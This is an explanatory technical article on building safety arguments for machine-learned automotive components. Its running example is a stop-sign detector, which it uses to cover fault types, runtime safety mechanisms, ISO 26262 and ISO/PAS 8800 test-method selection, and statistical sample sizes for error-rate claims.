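# Evidence for the safety of AI components: from fault injection, performance tests and error guessing to a safety argument

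## Safety arguments, faults and safety mechanisms in a learned component

An AI component is a system part whose behaviour comes from a trained model. Engineers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers (the weights) until the model reproduces those examples well. The finished model then goes into a car, a machine tool or a medical device. Where a wrong output could hurt somebody, the developer has to show beforehand that the risk is acceptable. For conventional software, reviewers do much of this work by comparing the code with its specification. They can check very little of a trained model this way, so the developer has to base the safety argument on test results and on the technical measures that catch the model's mistakes.

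A safety argument is the reasoning that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. A safety case is the documented argument together with its evidence, for a stated system and use. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988 killed 167 people. Railway and nuclear engineers work in much the same way.

### Claim, argument and evidence

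The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the detector ignores frames that are too dark to use". The evidence is a record of completed work, such as a test log, an analysis or a review. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim, and developers leave it out more often than the other two. Even fifty thousand passed tests don't support a claim about the product until somebody explains why the tests resemble the conditions in which it will run.

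Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s, presents the explanation as a diagram. Each kind of statement has its own shape, and arrows run from a claim down to whatever supports it. The example below is a small argument about a camera-based detector, with its elements listed from top to bottom.

| GSN element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal (the claim) | Rectangle | The detector never acts on a frame that is too dark for it |
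| Context | Rounded rectangle | "Too dark" means an average brightness below a limit *L* |
| Strategy (the reasoning step) | Parallelogram | Show that *L* is in the right place, then show that the check enforces it |
| Sub-goal on the limit | Rectangle | At brightness *L* and above, the detector meets its accuracy requirement |
| Solution for the limit (evidence) | Circle | Results of a performance test on dim images |
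| Sub-goal on the check | Rectangle | The check rejects every frame below *L* |
| Solution for the check (evidence) | Circle | Log of a test in which engineers darkened frames deliberately |

A small diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning nobody has supported it yet. The notation does not test whether the reasoning is sound, but it helps a reader find the weak point. In this case, the weak point is the context. A frame can have an acceptable average brightness while the sign is in deep shadow, and then the check lets the frame through and the detector misses the sign. Repeating the darkening test would not help, because the check works as defined.

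### A stop-sign detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), follows a road-sign detector from requirements to verification. A camera supplies a series of frames. Pre-processing cleans and resizes each frame, a neural network draws a box around every object it finds, and a classifier labels the contents of each box. The labels and positions go into a database that tracks objects over time, and a decision component uses the database to steer and brake the vehicle.

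The requirements start from the vehicle. A safety analysis sets how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. Dividing by the number of stop signs a vehicle expects to meet in that distance gives a permissible probability of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many frames, so the system architect can then decide how many correct frames the decision component needs. Speed and worst-case braking fix the distance. Out of this come three safety requirements for stop signs:

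- SR1: the component correctly detects stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign exists within 80 metres.
- SR2: where no stop sign exists at the location, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- SR3: the system places a detected sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Later tests must be consistent with the assumptions behind these figures. For example, with a one-second delay and a comfortable deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a vehicle can stop within the 80 metres from about 69 km/h. Higher speeds require a longer distance, so the speed limit belongs in the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is designed to operate.

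The 95% figure also leaves out how misses are spread over signs. A vehicle at a steady 50 km/h, with a camera taking 30 frames a second, covers 80 metres in just under six seconds and collects about 170 frames. If misses fell at random, the detector would miss the sign in eight or nine of those frames, with little effect on the tracking database. But misses tend to cluster, because a branch that hides a sign in one frame still hides it in the next. A detector that saw nineteen signs perfectly and missed the twentieth in every frame would also score 95%. It would satisfy the wording of SR1, but the vehicle would drive through one junction in twenty. The per-frame figure is therefore evidence of safety only when combined with a claim about how misses are spread over signs.

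SR2 can be read in two ways. It may require false detections to stay below 1% of the frames without a sign, or it may forbid the detector from ever reporting an absent sign with more than 99% confidence. Under the second reading, a detector that constantly reported absent signs at 98% confidence would pass. The first reading is more sensible and matches the form of SR1. Even so, a 1% rate at 30 frames a second means a false detection about every three seconds, which the decision component has to filter out by waiting for consistent detections across several frames. Otherwise, the vehicle could stop for no reason and be hit from behind. SR3 addresses a related hazard, in which a vehicle on the main road stops because the detector placed an exit-lane sign a few metres off.

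Hawkins then translates the three requirements into a measure that machine-learning engineers use, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines the share of reported signs that are real, the share of real signs that the detector reports, and how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones. The detector must reach this score across ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which give 1,728 combinations, including some that are impossible. Hawkins points out that the translation is itself a claim that needs support, since someone has to show that a detector scoring 0.90 meets SR1, SR2 and SR3. Two detectors with the same score can miss different numbers of nearby signs.

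### Faults, errors, failures, and where they come from

A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state or output that it causes, and a failure is the loss of the required function. Suppose a stray particle flips one bit in the memory that holds one of a detector's weights. The flipped bit is the fault. The error is the resulting drop in the detector's score for a stop sign ahead, from 0.93 to 0.02. The failure is that the vehicle does not stop. Many faults never cause a failure, because the affected weight has little influence on the output or because correct detections in other frames override the wrong one. The terms also depend on the level of the system. Engineers of the whole vehicle treat a failure of the detector as a fault that the vehicle should tolerate.

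A safety mechanism is a technical measure that detects a fault or error, or limits its effect, so that it does not cause harm. It differs from a safety function, which the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), defines, following the general standard IEC 61508, as a function that achieves or maintains a safe state in respect of a specific hazardous event. If a car's camera stops producing usable images, the check that detects this is a safety mechanism, and bringing the car to a halt is a safety function.

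Errors in an AI component come from three sources. The scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, lists all three under slightly different names.

Random hardware faults occur unpredictably, even in a correctly designed chip, as particles flip bits and transistors age. Engineers can estimate and reduce the rate of these faults, but they cannot eliminate them entirely.

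Systematic faults are mistakes in the software or in the tools that built it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes the resulting failures as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove. In a vision system, a typical systematic fault is a swap of colour channels. The training software reads images as red, green, blue, but the vehicle's software reads them as blue, green, red, so red stop signs appear blue to the network. Every car in the fleet has the fault at the same time, and one correction removes it from all of them.

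A component has a functional insufficiency when it works as built but does not perform well enough in some conditions, even with no defect in the chip or the code. Hawkins found too few images of heavy rain in the example's data and added synthetic ones. In the verification tests, the chosen model reached its required score up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. In thicker haze, it may miss the sign even if the hardware and code have no defects.

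Engineers can often tell hardware faults, systematic faults and functional insufficiencies apart by replaying the frame on a second, healthy unit. If the wrong output disappears, the hardware is suspect. If it stays, they can run the same frame through the reference version of the model on the developer's own computers. A right answer there points to a systematic fault in the vehicle's software or in the tool that converted the model, while the same wrong answer suggests a functional insufficiency. However, a bug in the training software also produces the same wrong answer in both versions, so this procedure can't distinguish it from a functional insufficiency. Label errors are also hard to classify, because a person who draws a box in the wrong place has made an ordinary human mistake, but the result is poor performance. Hawkins deals with labels through requirements on the data, which in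 effect treats bad labels as a cause of functional insufficiency.

Hawkins's example covers only functional insufficiencies, on the assumption that other work deals with hardware failures and systematic faults in the computing platform. A full safety case for the detector has to include that work.

### Why code review says little about the weights

The program that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies the input by tables of weights, applies a simple function to the results, and repeats this for each layer. A reviewer can check every line and confirm that the multiplication is correct.

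Code coverage also fails to show whether a neural network works. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, and in conventional software a low figure suggests that some behaviour is untested. In a neural network, a single frame passes through practically every statement, so one photograph of an empty car park can bring coverage of the network code close to 100%. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would make the detector useless without changing the code, the review findings or the coverage, so neither code review nor coverage measures the difference between a good detector and a useless one.

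The underlying cause is a missing specification. Conventional code has a document that states what each part should do, and a reviewer compares the code with it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes functions built by machine learning as "less specification-driven" and based more on observation of data. Developers train a network to recognise stop signs because nobody can write down which pixel patterns make one, so a reviewer has no line of a specification to compare with an individual weight.

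A detector with frozen weights will normally return the same boxes for the same frame on the same hardware, but nobody can predict its output for a frame that differs slightly from every frame in the tests. Embedded Computing Design's blog post *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) explains the difficulty differently. It says that older safety standards assume the same output for the same input and that machine-learning models break this assumption, which is mostly wrong for such a detector. The post is more accurate in saying that a trained network has no source code to audit in the traditional sense.

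Review is still useful for all the code around the weights, including the pre-processing, the code that merges overlapping boxes and the tool that compresses the model for the vehicle's chip. The swapped colour channels are the kind of fault that a careful reviewer finds. Most safety mechanisms are also conventional code that a reviewer can check against a specification, which is one reason for a safety argument to rely on them.

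### Four safety mechanisms for the detector

The image-quality check comes from the BSI use case, and the map cross-check is based on a hint there. The range check and the input monitor were added for illustration.

| Mechanism | How it works | Main target | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-quality check | Rejects frames that are too dark, too noisy or damaged | Sensor faults; frames outside the detector's limits | Hawkins |
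| Range check on activations | Compares values inside the network with limits recorded in advance | Random hardware faults | Added |
| Input monitor | Flags frames unlike those in training and testing | Functional insufficiencies | Added |
| Map cross-check | Compares detected signs with signs on a map | Missed and false detections from any source | Hint in Hawkins, developed here |

The image-quality check is part of the pre-processing. Hawkins suggests low light, high noise, camera damage and dead pixels as grounds for rejecting an image, and a rejection could trigger a safe state of the vehicle. The check also helps the detector's developer, because the network then has to perform only on images that pass. Limits that are too loose admit bad images, while limits that are too strict stop the car needlessly in traffic, creating the same rear-end hazard that SR2 is meant to prevent.

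The range check works on activations, the intermediate values that each layer passes to the next. Before release, engineers run a large set of ordinary frames through the network and record the lowest and highest value in each layer. On the road, a value outside those limits raises an alarm, or the software cuts it back to the limit. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which any range check would catch. Flipping the lowest bit changes 0.5 by about 0.00000006, which seldom matters. Other flips can produce a value that is wrong but still within the limits. The range check therefore cannot rule out silent data corruption, in which a hardware fault causes a wrong output without raising an alarm.

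An input monitor compares each frame with the network's training data, for instance by measuring how far the frame's internal representation lies from those of the training images. It can flag unfamiliar frames that pass the image-quality check, such as a sharp, well-lit photograph of a sign half covered in snow. However, unfamiliarity is only a rough indicator of error, because the detector may handle the snow well and fail on a frame that looks normal. Many input monitors are themselves trained models, and these need their own safety arguments.

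On using a map, Hawkins says only that a system may use the vehicle's GPS location to estimate how likely a stop sign is. A mechanism based on this idea would compare the signs the detector reports with the signs a map shows at that place. When the map has a stop sign and the detector reports none, the cautious response is to slow down. It is harder to respond when the detector reports a sign that the map lacks. The detection may be false, or the sign may be a temporary one that road workers put up that morning, so the system cannot simply discard it. Ordinary satellite positioning has errors of several metres, so it cannot confirm the 1.2 metres in SR3.

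### What the standards cover

ISO 26262 covers functional safety in road vehicles, which concerns harm caused by malfunctioning electronic systems. It also defines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade from A to D, with D requiring the strictest measures. Engineers assign an ASIL to a hazard according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. Hawkins's three requirements have no ASIL. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies in systems whose safety depends on using sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, tailors or extends both standards for AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in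 January 2024, applies to every industry. It describes the use of AI inside safety functions, the use of conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not set pass marks. Its introduction states that the range of applications and the pace of the technology make detailed requirements on the process or the product impossible, so the document concentrates on principles for building an argument specific to each project. The older vehicle standards still cover hazard analysis. The 95% and the 80 metres are therefore one author's example figures for an imagined vehicle, and a developer who uses them cannot claim the authority of ISO/PAS 8800 for them.

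A successor to the technical report, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed in three parts. The German standards body lists a part with requirements (DIN's *Artificial intelligence*) and a part with guidance (DIN). Both projects began in February 2025, and their scope closely follows that of TR 5469. TR 5469 is descriptive, whereas the first part of the new document would set requirements. The latest public entries still show drafts. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which collects application examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Slides from a June 2026 workshop of ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical Linux, also mark ISO 22440 as a draft (*AI-based Tooling*, 2026). A developer who wants to claim conformity in October 2026 should first check the document's current stage.

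ISO also lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. On 7 October 2026, a project for a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, entered the committee's work programme. It will define the vocabulary for an ISO 8800 series. Its draft scope uses the term "AI errors" where the 2024 text of ISO/PAS 8800 lists insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, so a safety case written today should state its own definitions in full.

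## Choosing test methods for each safety mechanism

Before choosing tests for a safety mechanism, the developer has to state numerical claims about what it does. No test can refute a claim as vague as "the range check protects the detector against bit flips", because one caught flip supports it and even a thousand missed flips do not strictly contradict it. The standards suggest test methods for each kind of claim. These methods suit mechanisms that catch broken hardware better than mechanisms that catch poor performance by a fault-free network. The stop-sign detector has both kinds of mechanism.

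### Writing a testable claim

A testable claim names the faults or errors that the mechanism covers, the share of them it must detect, the false alarms allowed, the time it has to react, and the safe response. For the range check on activations, with figures invented for illustration, it could read:

> When a single bit flip in the weights or activations would make the detector miss a stop sign, the range check raises an alarm within 100 milliseconds in at least 90% of cases. It raises at most one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving. After an alarm, the software discards the frame and reloads the weights from protected memory. If the alarm returns, the vehicle slows down and stops.

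Naming single-bit flips also shows which faults the claim leaves out, such as two flips in the same number or a multiplier that always returns zero. Another mechanism has to cover those faults, or the safety argument has to include reasons why they are rare enough to accept.

The share needs a stated denominator. Suppose engineers inject 1,000 flips, of which 900 don't affect the output and 100 make the detector lose a sign, and the check catches 40 of those 100. They can report 94% if they count the harmless flips as handled, but the claim above covers only the dangerous flips, of which the check catches 40%. ISO 26262's single-point fault metric for hardware does credit harmless faults, with targets of 90%, 97% and 99% for ASIL B, C and D. But that metric describes the hardware of a whole system, so a developer can't use its targets in a claim about a single mechanism.

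A false alarm rate needs a unit, because one in 1,000 frames is very different from one in 1,000 hours of driving. At 30 frames a second, the first means 108 false alarms an hour, and the second means one in 108 million frames.

Developers can easily leave the safe response out of their tests, because the mechanism's software only raises an alarm and software developed by someone else brakes the car. A test that reads only the alarm flag doesn't check the part of the claim that covers the safe response.

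### The fault-tolerant time interval

The time limit in the claim comes from the vehicle's fault-tolerant time interval, which ISO 26262 defines as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system must detect the fault and bring the vehicle to a safe state within that interval.

Suppose a flipped weight blinds the detector just as a stop sign comes within 80 metres. Unlike a flipped activation, which spoils one frame, a flipped weight stays wrong until the software reloads it. At 50 km/h the vehicle reaches the sign in 5.8 seconds, which is the fault-tolerant time interval for this case. With the delay and deceleration assumed earlier, the vehicle needs 46 metres to stop, so the mechanism has to request a stop within the first 34 metres, which gives it less than half of that interval.

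| Speed | Time to reach the sign from 80 m | Distance needed to stop | Time left to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 5.8 s | 46 m | 2.4 s |
| 60 km/h | 4.8 s | 63 m | 1.0 s |
| 69 km/h | 4.2 s | 80 m | None |

The earlier limit of about 69 km/h is too high when a safety mechanism must first detect a fault. The developer has to lower the speed limit in the operational design domain, accept harder braking, or require detection from further away.

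For a different hazard, the same mechanism may have a much shorter interval in which to act. If a fault makes the detector report a sign that isn't there, the danger to the car behind begins when the brakes engage. The mechanism has to stop the false detection before it reaches the decision component, because releasing the brakes afterwards may be too late.

The fault-tolerant time interval also determines how often a periodic check must run. In a safety document for one of its automotive chips, Texas Instruments (2022) says the system integrator should choose the frequency based on constraints such as this interval. A checksum over the detector's weights that runs every ten seconds may catch nearly every flipped bit but still run too infrequently at 50 km/h, where only 2.4 seconds are available.

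### How ISO 26262 pairs purposes with methods

Part 4 of ISO 26262, which covers development at the system level, organises tests by purpose. For each purpose, ISO (2018) lists suitable methods and grades them for each ASIL. The grade "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against.

The pairing is clearest at the level where engineers first run the software on its hardware. ISO lists performance tests and back-to-back tests for showing that a mechanism has the right functional performance, accuracy and timing. In back-to-back tests, engineers feed the same inputs to the product and to a simulation model and compare the responses. For showing that a mechanism is effective at detecting hardware faults, ISO lists fault injection and error guessing. It explains in a footnote that engineers inject faults because safety mechanisms "are not invoked"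 during normal operation. A car may run for months without a dangerous bit flip, so ordinary driving provides almost no evidence of the range check's ability to catch one. Error guessing draws on expert knowledge and lessons learned, and ISO calls it effective provided the tester has experience with similar products.

ISO's system-level table lists performance tests, fault injection and error guessing together as methods for testing accuracy, timing and failure-mode coverage. Its vehicle-level table also combines these purposes. The common summary, that fault injection and error guessing test effectiveness while performance tests check accuracy and timing, is therefore exact only for the hardware-software level.

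| Level | Purpose | Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-software | Accuracy and timing | Performance test | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Hardware-software | Effectiveness | Fault injection | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Hardware-software | Effectiveness | Error guessing | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| System | Accuracy, timing and coverage | Performance test | o | + | + | ++ |
| System | Accuracy, timing and coverage | Fault injection | + | + | ++ | ++ |
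| System | Accuracy, timing and coverage | Error guessing | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Vehicle | Accuracy and timing | Performance test | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Vehicle | Accuracy and timing | Fault injection | o | + | ++ | ++ |
| Vehicle | Accuracy and timing | Error guessing | o | + | ++ | ++ |

Fault injection was linked to the effectiveness of safety mechanisms before the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard*, written before the first edition, reports that fault injection is highly recommended for ASIL C and D at the system level. *Using Fault Injection to Verify an AUTOSAR Application*, a paper on software built to a common architecture for car computers, describes fault injection as the standard's dedicated technique for assessing whether safety mechanisms work.

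ISO labels the methods in these tables 1a, 1b and so on, which under the standard's reading rules makes them alternatives, so a grade of ++ does not make any particular test mandatory. The developer picks a suitable combination, prefers methods with higher grades and gives a rationale. ISO is stricter about the purposes of the tests than about the methods. At the hardware-software level, it requires developers to demonstrate accuracy and timing from ASIL B upwards and effectiveness from ASIL C upwards, and recommends these demonstrations at lower levels.

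Some tests are practical only at certain levels. On a complete system, engineers can realistically inject simple faults, such as a pin stuck at one value. For a particle strike inside a chip, ISO refers them to a more detailed method in Part 11, which covers semiconductors. Most of the evidence for the range check will therefore come from tests below the system level. The range check also needs stress tests, which ISO lists under robustness, because it shares the processor with the network and may finish late under full load.

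ISO also calls for evidence covering every configuration that goes into series production, although a justified subset may be enough. A manufacturer that fits two camera models must therefore test the image-quality check on both or justify testing it on only one.

### What changes for a learned component

In the BSI use case, Hawkins lists the requirements that ISO/PAS 8800 adds for deriving test cases. Testers derive the cases for an AI component from requirements analysis, equivalence classes, boundary values and error guessing, a list ISO/PAS 8800 takes from Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software. Each case needs pass/fail criteria, and together the cases must adequately verify the component's safety requirements across its specified input space. The developer has to test both the components that can run alone and the integrated AI system.

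An equivalence class is a group of inputs that the software should treat alike, so that a few members can stand for the rest. In the image-quality check, every frame darker than the limit *L* takes the same branch of the code, so a few dark frames are a fair sample. Nothing guarantees that the network treats the members of a class alike. The class "medium rain" comes from a table that Hawkins wrote, and the network may respond quite differently to two frames in that class. Such classes still help testers spread their effort over the operating conditions, but each class needs many frames.

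Boundary values raise a similar difficulty. For the image-quality check, the tester picks frames just below *L*, exactly at *L* and just above it. The network has no written boundary, so testers have to find one by experiment. Hawkins's model kept its required score up to a haze level of 0.5. This limit came from DeepCert, a method that combines tests with formal verification to find how far a condition can worsen before the model fails.

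Pass/fail criteria are simple for a check that accepts or rejects a frame. For the detector, SR1 tolerates misses in 5% of frames, so a single missed frame cannot fail the component. The tester can instead define the test case as a set of frames, say 2,000 in medium rain, and fix the required score beforehand. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point out a conflict with Part 6. In conventional software every failed test is serious because a programmer can remove an error once a test finds it, whereas a trained network normally still makes some errors on its test set. A criterion for the whole set resolves the formal conflict, but reviewers should still look at the individual misses in case most show the same kind of sign.

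Salay and Czarnecki also ask for an analysis of why each test passed or failed. Suppose a tool that darkens frames also damages the file header, and the image-quality check rejects the frame because of the header. The test counts as a pass even though it didn't test the brightness limit.

Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 is a gap analysis between ISO 26262 and machine learning. It is informative, so it advises without adding requirements. In ISO's draft of August 2024, the subsection on tailoring Part 4 takes up about a page and the one on tailoring Part 6 about six. The difference is plausible, since Part 6 was written for source code, while Part 4 treats a system largely as components with interfaces, and its pairing of purposes with tests holds whatever is inside a component.

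Salay and Czarnecki did this kind of tailoring requirement by requirement for the 2011 edition of Part 6. They find that, among the standard's unit-testing methods, interface tests and resource-usage tests can be used unchanged. Requirements-based tests can cover only what the developer can write down in a partial specification. Fault injection can be used if engineers adapt it to the type of model, for instance by randomly altering a network's weights. Part 6 recommends fault injection somewhat less strongly than Part 4 does. Hitex's *Fault Injection and Robustness Testing* (2018) lists it as recommended for unit testing at ASIL A to C and highly recommended only at ASIL D.

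Back-to-back comparison between a model and its code is the only unit-testing method that Salay and Czarnecki reject for machine learning. That looks too strict for a deployed detector, because the developer can use the original network on a workstation as a reference and compare its boxes with those from the compressed version on the vehicle's chip. A comparison that starts from the camera's raw frames would also expose the swapped colour channels described earlier.

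They also calculated how much of Part 6 remains usable under different conditions. They gave each method a weight of 1 where the standard recommends it and 2 where it highly recommends it, then divided the weight of the applicable methods by the total and averaged the result over the four ASILs.

| Condition | Verification methods still applicable | Testing methods still applicable |
|---|---|---|
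| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

Verification here means activities such as inspections and static analysis. The scores depend on the two researchers' judgement of which methods apply, and they count methods regardless of how many errors each one finds. But they suggest that the missing specification limits testing far more than the unreadable weights do. This favours safety mechanisms, because although nobody can fully specify what a stop sign looks like, a developer can specify what an input monitor must flag, how often and how fast. Tests can then check the monitor against that specification, even if the monitor is itself a trained model.

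### Selecting tests by risk

ISO 26262 gives two mechanisms with the same ASIL the same grades, even if one is fifty lines of code and the other is a neural network. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025), a technical specification for all industries, would have the developer start from a list of risks. The developer identifies what could go wrong and estimates how severe and how likely the consequences would be. The developer then combines these estimates into an exposure level, ranks the risks and chooses treatments.

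A treatment can be an extra level of testing, a type of test, a review, or a technique such as equivalence classes. It can also be something other than a test. ISO/IEC gives a shortage of trained program designers as an example of a risk that risk-based testing does not directly address.

The method differs most from ISO 26262 in how it treats likelihood. An ASIL doesn't estimate how likely the mechanism's developers are to have made a mistake. ISO/IEC bases likelihood on factors such as the complexity of the system, the quality of the requirements, the capabilities of the staff and historical information. Based on these factors, a learned input monitor should get far more testing than a range check with the same ASIL.

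ISO/IEC also places two levels of testing between unit tests and integration tests. Data quality testing examines the data used to develop a model, and model testing examines the model itself. A learned input monitor needs both. A range check contains no model, but its limits come from recorded frames, so the quality of that data should be checked too. If the recordings contain no night driving, the range check may raise repeated false alarms on the first dark road, even if its code is correct.

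Treating one risk can increase another, as ISO/IEC warns and the limits of the image-quality check showed earlier. The claim must therefore set both a minimum detection rate and a limit on false alarms.

A developer can use the two documents together, with ISO 26262 as a minimum list of test methods and the risk ranking as a guide to where to focus effort. If the team relies on the ranking alone and nobody thinks of bit flips, the plan will not include a test for them. The ISO 26262 tables would at least have prompted someone to ask about fault injection.

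### Tests for the detector's four mechanisms

The table below applies these pairings to the stop-sign detector. The limits are invented, and a real project would derive them from the vehicle's safety analysis.

| Mechanism | Claim | Method | Reason for the choice | Result that refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-quality check | Rejects every frame darker than *L* or with more than 50 dead pixels | Fault injection: darken frames, switch off pixels | A healthy camera in daylight seldom produces such frames | One such frame passes |
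| Image-quality check | Rejects at most 1 in 100,000 usable frames | Performance test on recorded drives | A rate has to come from ordinary frames in realistic proportions | A higher rejection rate |
| Range check | Catches at least 90% of the single-bit flips that would lose a sign | Fault injection in weights and activations | Natural flips are too rare to wait for | A lower share caught |
| Range check | Raises its alarm within 100 milliseconds | Performance test on the vehicle's chip under full load | Timing depends on the chip and on competing software | One late alarm |
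| Input monitor | Flags at least 80% of the frames in which a healthy detector misses a sign | Error guessing to find difficult conditions, then a performance test to measure the share | Nothing is broken, so there is no hardware fault to inject | A lower share, or no flags at all in one condition, such as snow on the sign |
| Input monitor | Flags at most 1 in 10,000 frames that the detector handles correctly | Performance test on recorded drives | Same as for the rejection rate above | A higher rate |
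| Map cross-check | If the map shows a sign and the detector reports none, requests braking at least 46 metres before the sign at 50 km/h | Fault injection: delete the detector's output | Engineers can trigger the response without waiting for a real miss | One late or absent request |
| Map cross-check | Does not discard a real sign because the map lacks it | Error guessing: roadworks, an outdated map, a position fix on the parallel road | Experience shows where maps and positioning go wrong | One real sign discarded |

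The input monitor fits the standards least well. ISO's effectiveness table refers to hardware fault detection, and an input monitor detects no hardware faults. Error guessing is therefore chosen for it by analogy, which should be stated openly in the safety argument. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 partly fills the gap by extending the guidance to AI used as a safety mechanism. A learned monitor that has safety requirements therefore needs its own test cases and pass/fail criteria, as the detector does.

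Error guessing gives a different kind of result from the other methods because the tester chose cases that looked difficult, such as the roadworks and the outdated map. Passing nine of ten such cases does not mean that the cross-check works 90% of the time on the road. The monitor's 80% figure therefore also needs a performance test, using missed signs collected in a way that resembles real driving.

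All these rows test one mechanism at a time. For deriving integration tests, ISO also lists the analysis of common conditions and sources of dependent failures. This clearly applies to the range check, which runs on the same chip as the network. A dip in the supply voltage could corrupt a weight and stall the check at the same moment. A test that briefly lowers the voltage while the detector is running would reveal this failure, but a campaign of single-bit flips would not.

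### Average accuracy as evidence for a monitor

An input monitor's overall accuracy does not show whether it works. If a detector gets 100 of 10,000 test frames wrong, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate, because it classifies the other 9,900 frames correctly, but it catches none of the errors. A monitor that flags 90 of the 100 bad frames and also flags 290 good ones makes 300 mistakes, so it is only 97% accurate, even though it catches most of the errors.

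The right measure for a claim about coverage is the share of bad frames flagged, because good frames outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1 and dominate an average over all frames. That share is 0% for the silent monitor and 90% for the other. False alarms need a separate figure. The second monitor flags 290 of 9,900 good frames, which is 2.9%, or nearly one false alarm a second at 30 frames a second. It would therefore satisfy the 80% claim in the table but far exceed the limit on false alarms. Requiring several flagged frames in a row might fix that, but the monitor would react somewhat more slowly.

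Reporting the detector's score with the monitor switched on would be no better. If the test frames contain few conditions that the monitor should flag, the score barely depends on the monitor.

### Which tests, and how many

Critics of method tables can fairly object that they specify which kinds of test to run but not how many tests are enough. A developer could tick every row of the ISO 26262 tables after running a single test for each. The ++ beside "fault injection test" applies equally whether the developer injects one bit flip or a million.

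ISO/PAS 8800 does not give the number either, and leaves each project to argue that its testing is sufficient. In their conference slides *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) quote the relevant passage and propose using the document as an interim measure outside the car industry, for example in aerospace, rail and nuclear engineering. They also state that without specified requirements, confidence in machine learning depends heavily on the adequacy of testing. This makes the lack of a number for adequacy harder to overlook.

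Setting a fixed number of tests would probably be worse than leaving the number open. A thousand injected bit flips may be plenty for a checksum, whose behaviour follows from arithmetic, and far too few for an input monitor that has to handle forty kinds of weather and damage. But an open number lets a developer run some tests, look at the results and then argue that the tests were sufficient. An assessor can prevent this by asking for a document, dated before the first test, that states the claims, their limits and the results that would refute them. The document should also justify the planned number of tests, largely on statistical grounds if the claim is about a rate or a share.

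## How much performance testing supports a stated error rate

A performance test measures accuracy, an error rate or timing against a stated limit. For an error rate, the developer can calculate the required number of trials before testing. Suppose the vehicle's safety analysis allows the detector to miss at most one stop sign in 1,000. The developer writes down the metric and the limit, defines what counts as one trial, and collects test data not used in training. After the test, the developer computes an upper bound on the miss rate and breaks the results down by condition. The arithmetic is simple, and developers usually make the more serious mistakes in defining a trial and choosing the data.

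### Sample sizes and confidence bounds

If the detector misses each sign independently with probability *p*, it finds all of *n* signs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer picks a small probability α, usually 5%, and chooses *n* so that a detector exactly at the limit has at most that chance of a test without a miss. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to α and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*)

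For *p* = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the result is 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995 signs without a miss. For small *p*, engineers often use the shortcut 3/*p*, which gives 3,000. Weaker claims need far fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies trained by reinforcement learning, needs about 45 failure-free episodes to support a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. The formula also applies to random samples of injected hardware faults, but the number of trials becomes impractical for very rare failures.

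The 95% means that a detector with a miss rate of 0.1% or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. This differs from a 95% probability that the tested detector's miss rate is below 0.1%, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach to that probability, so an assessor with less prior confidence in a classifier needs more failure-free classifications to reach the same conclusion.

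When the detector misses some signs, the developer can use the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. For *k* misses in *n* signs, the upper bound is the miss rate *u* at which *k* or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly α:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *u*ⁱ (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* signs out of *n*. As *Available Guardrails* (2026) points out, the bound lies at or below the limit exactly when a detector at the limit would have at most an α chance of doing so well. For a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, the formula gives these test sizes:

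| Signs missed | Signs needed | Miss rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 0.021% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 0.032% |
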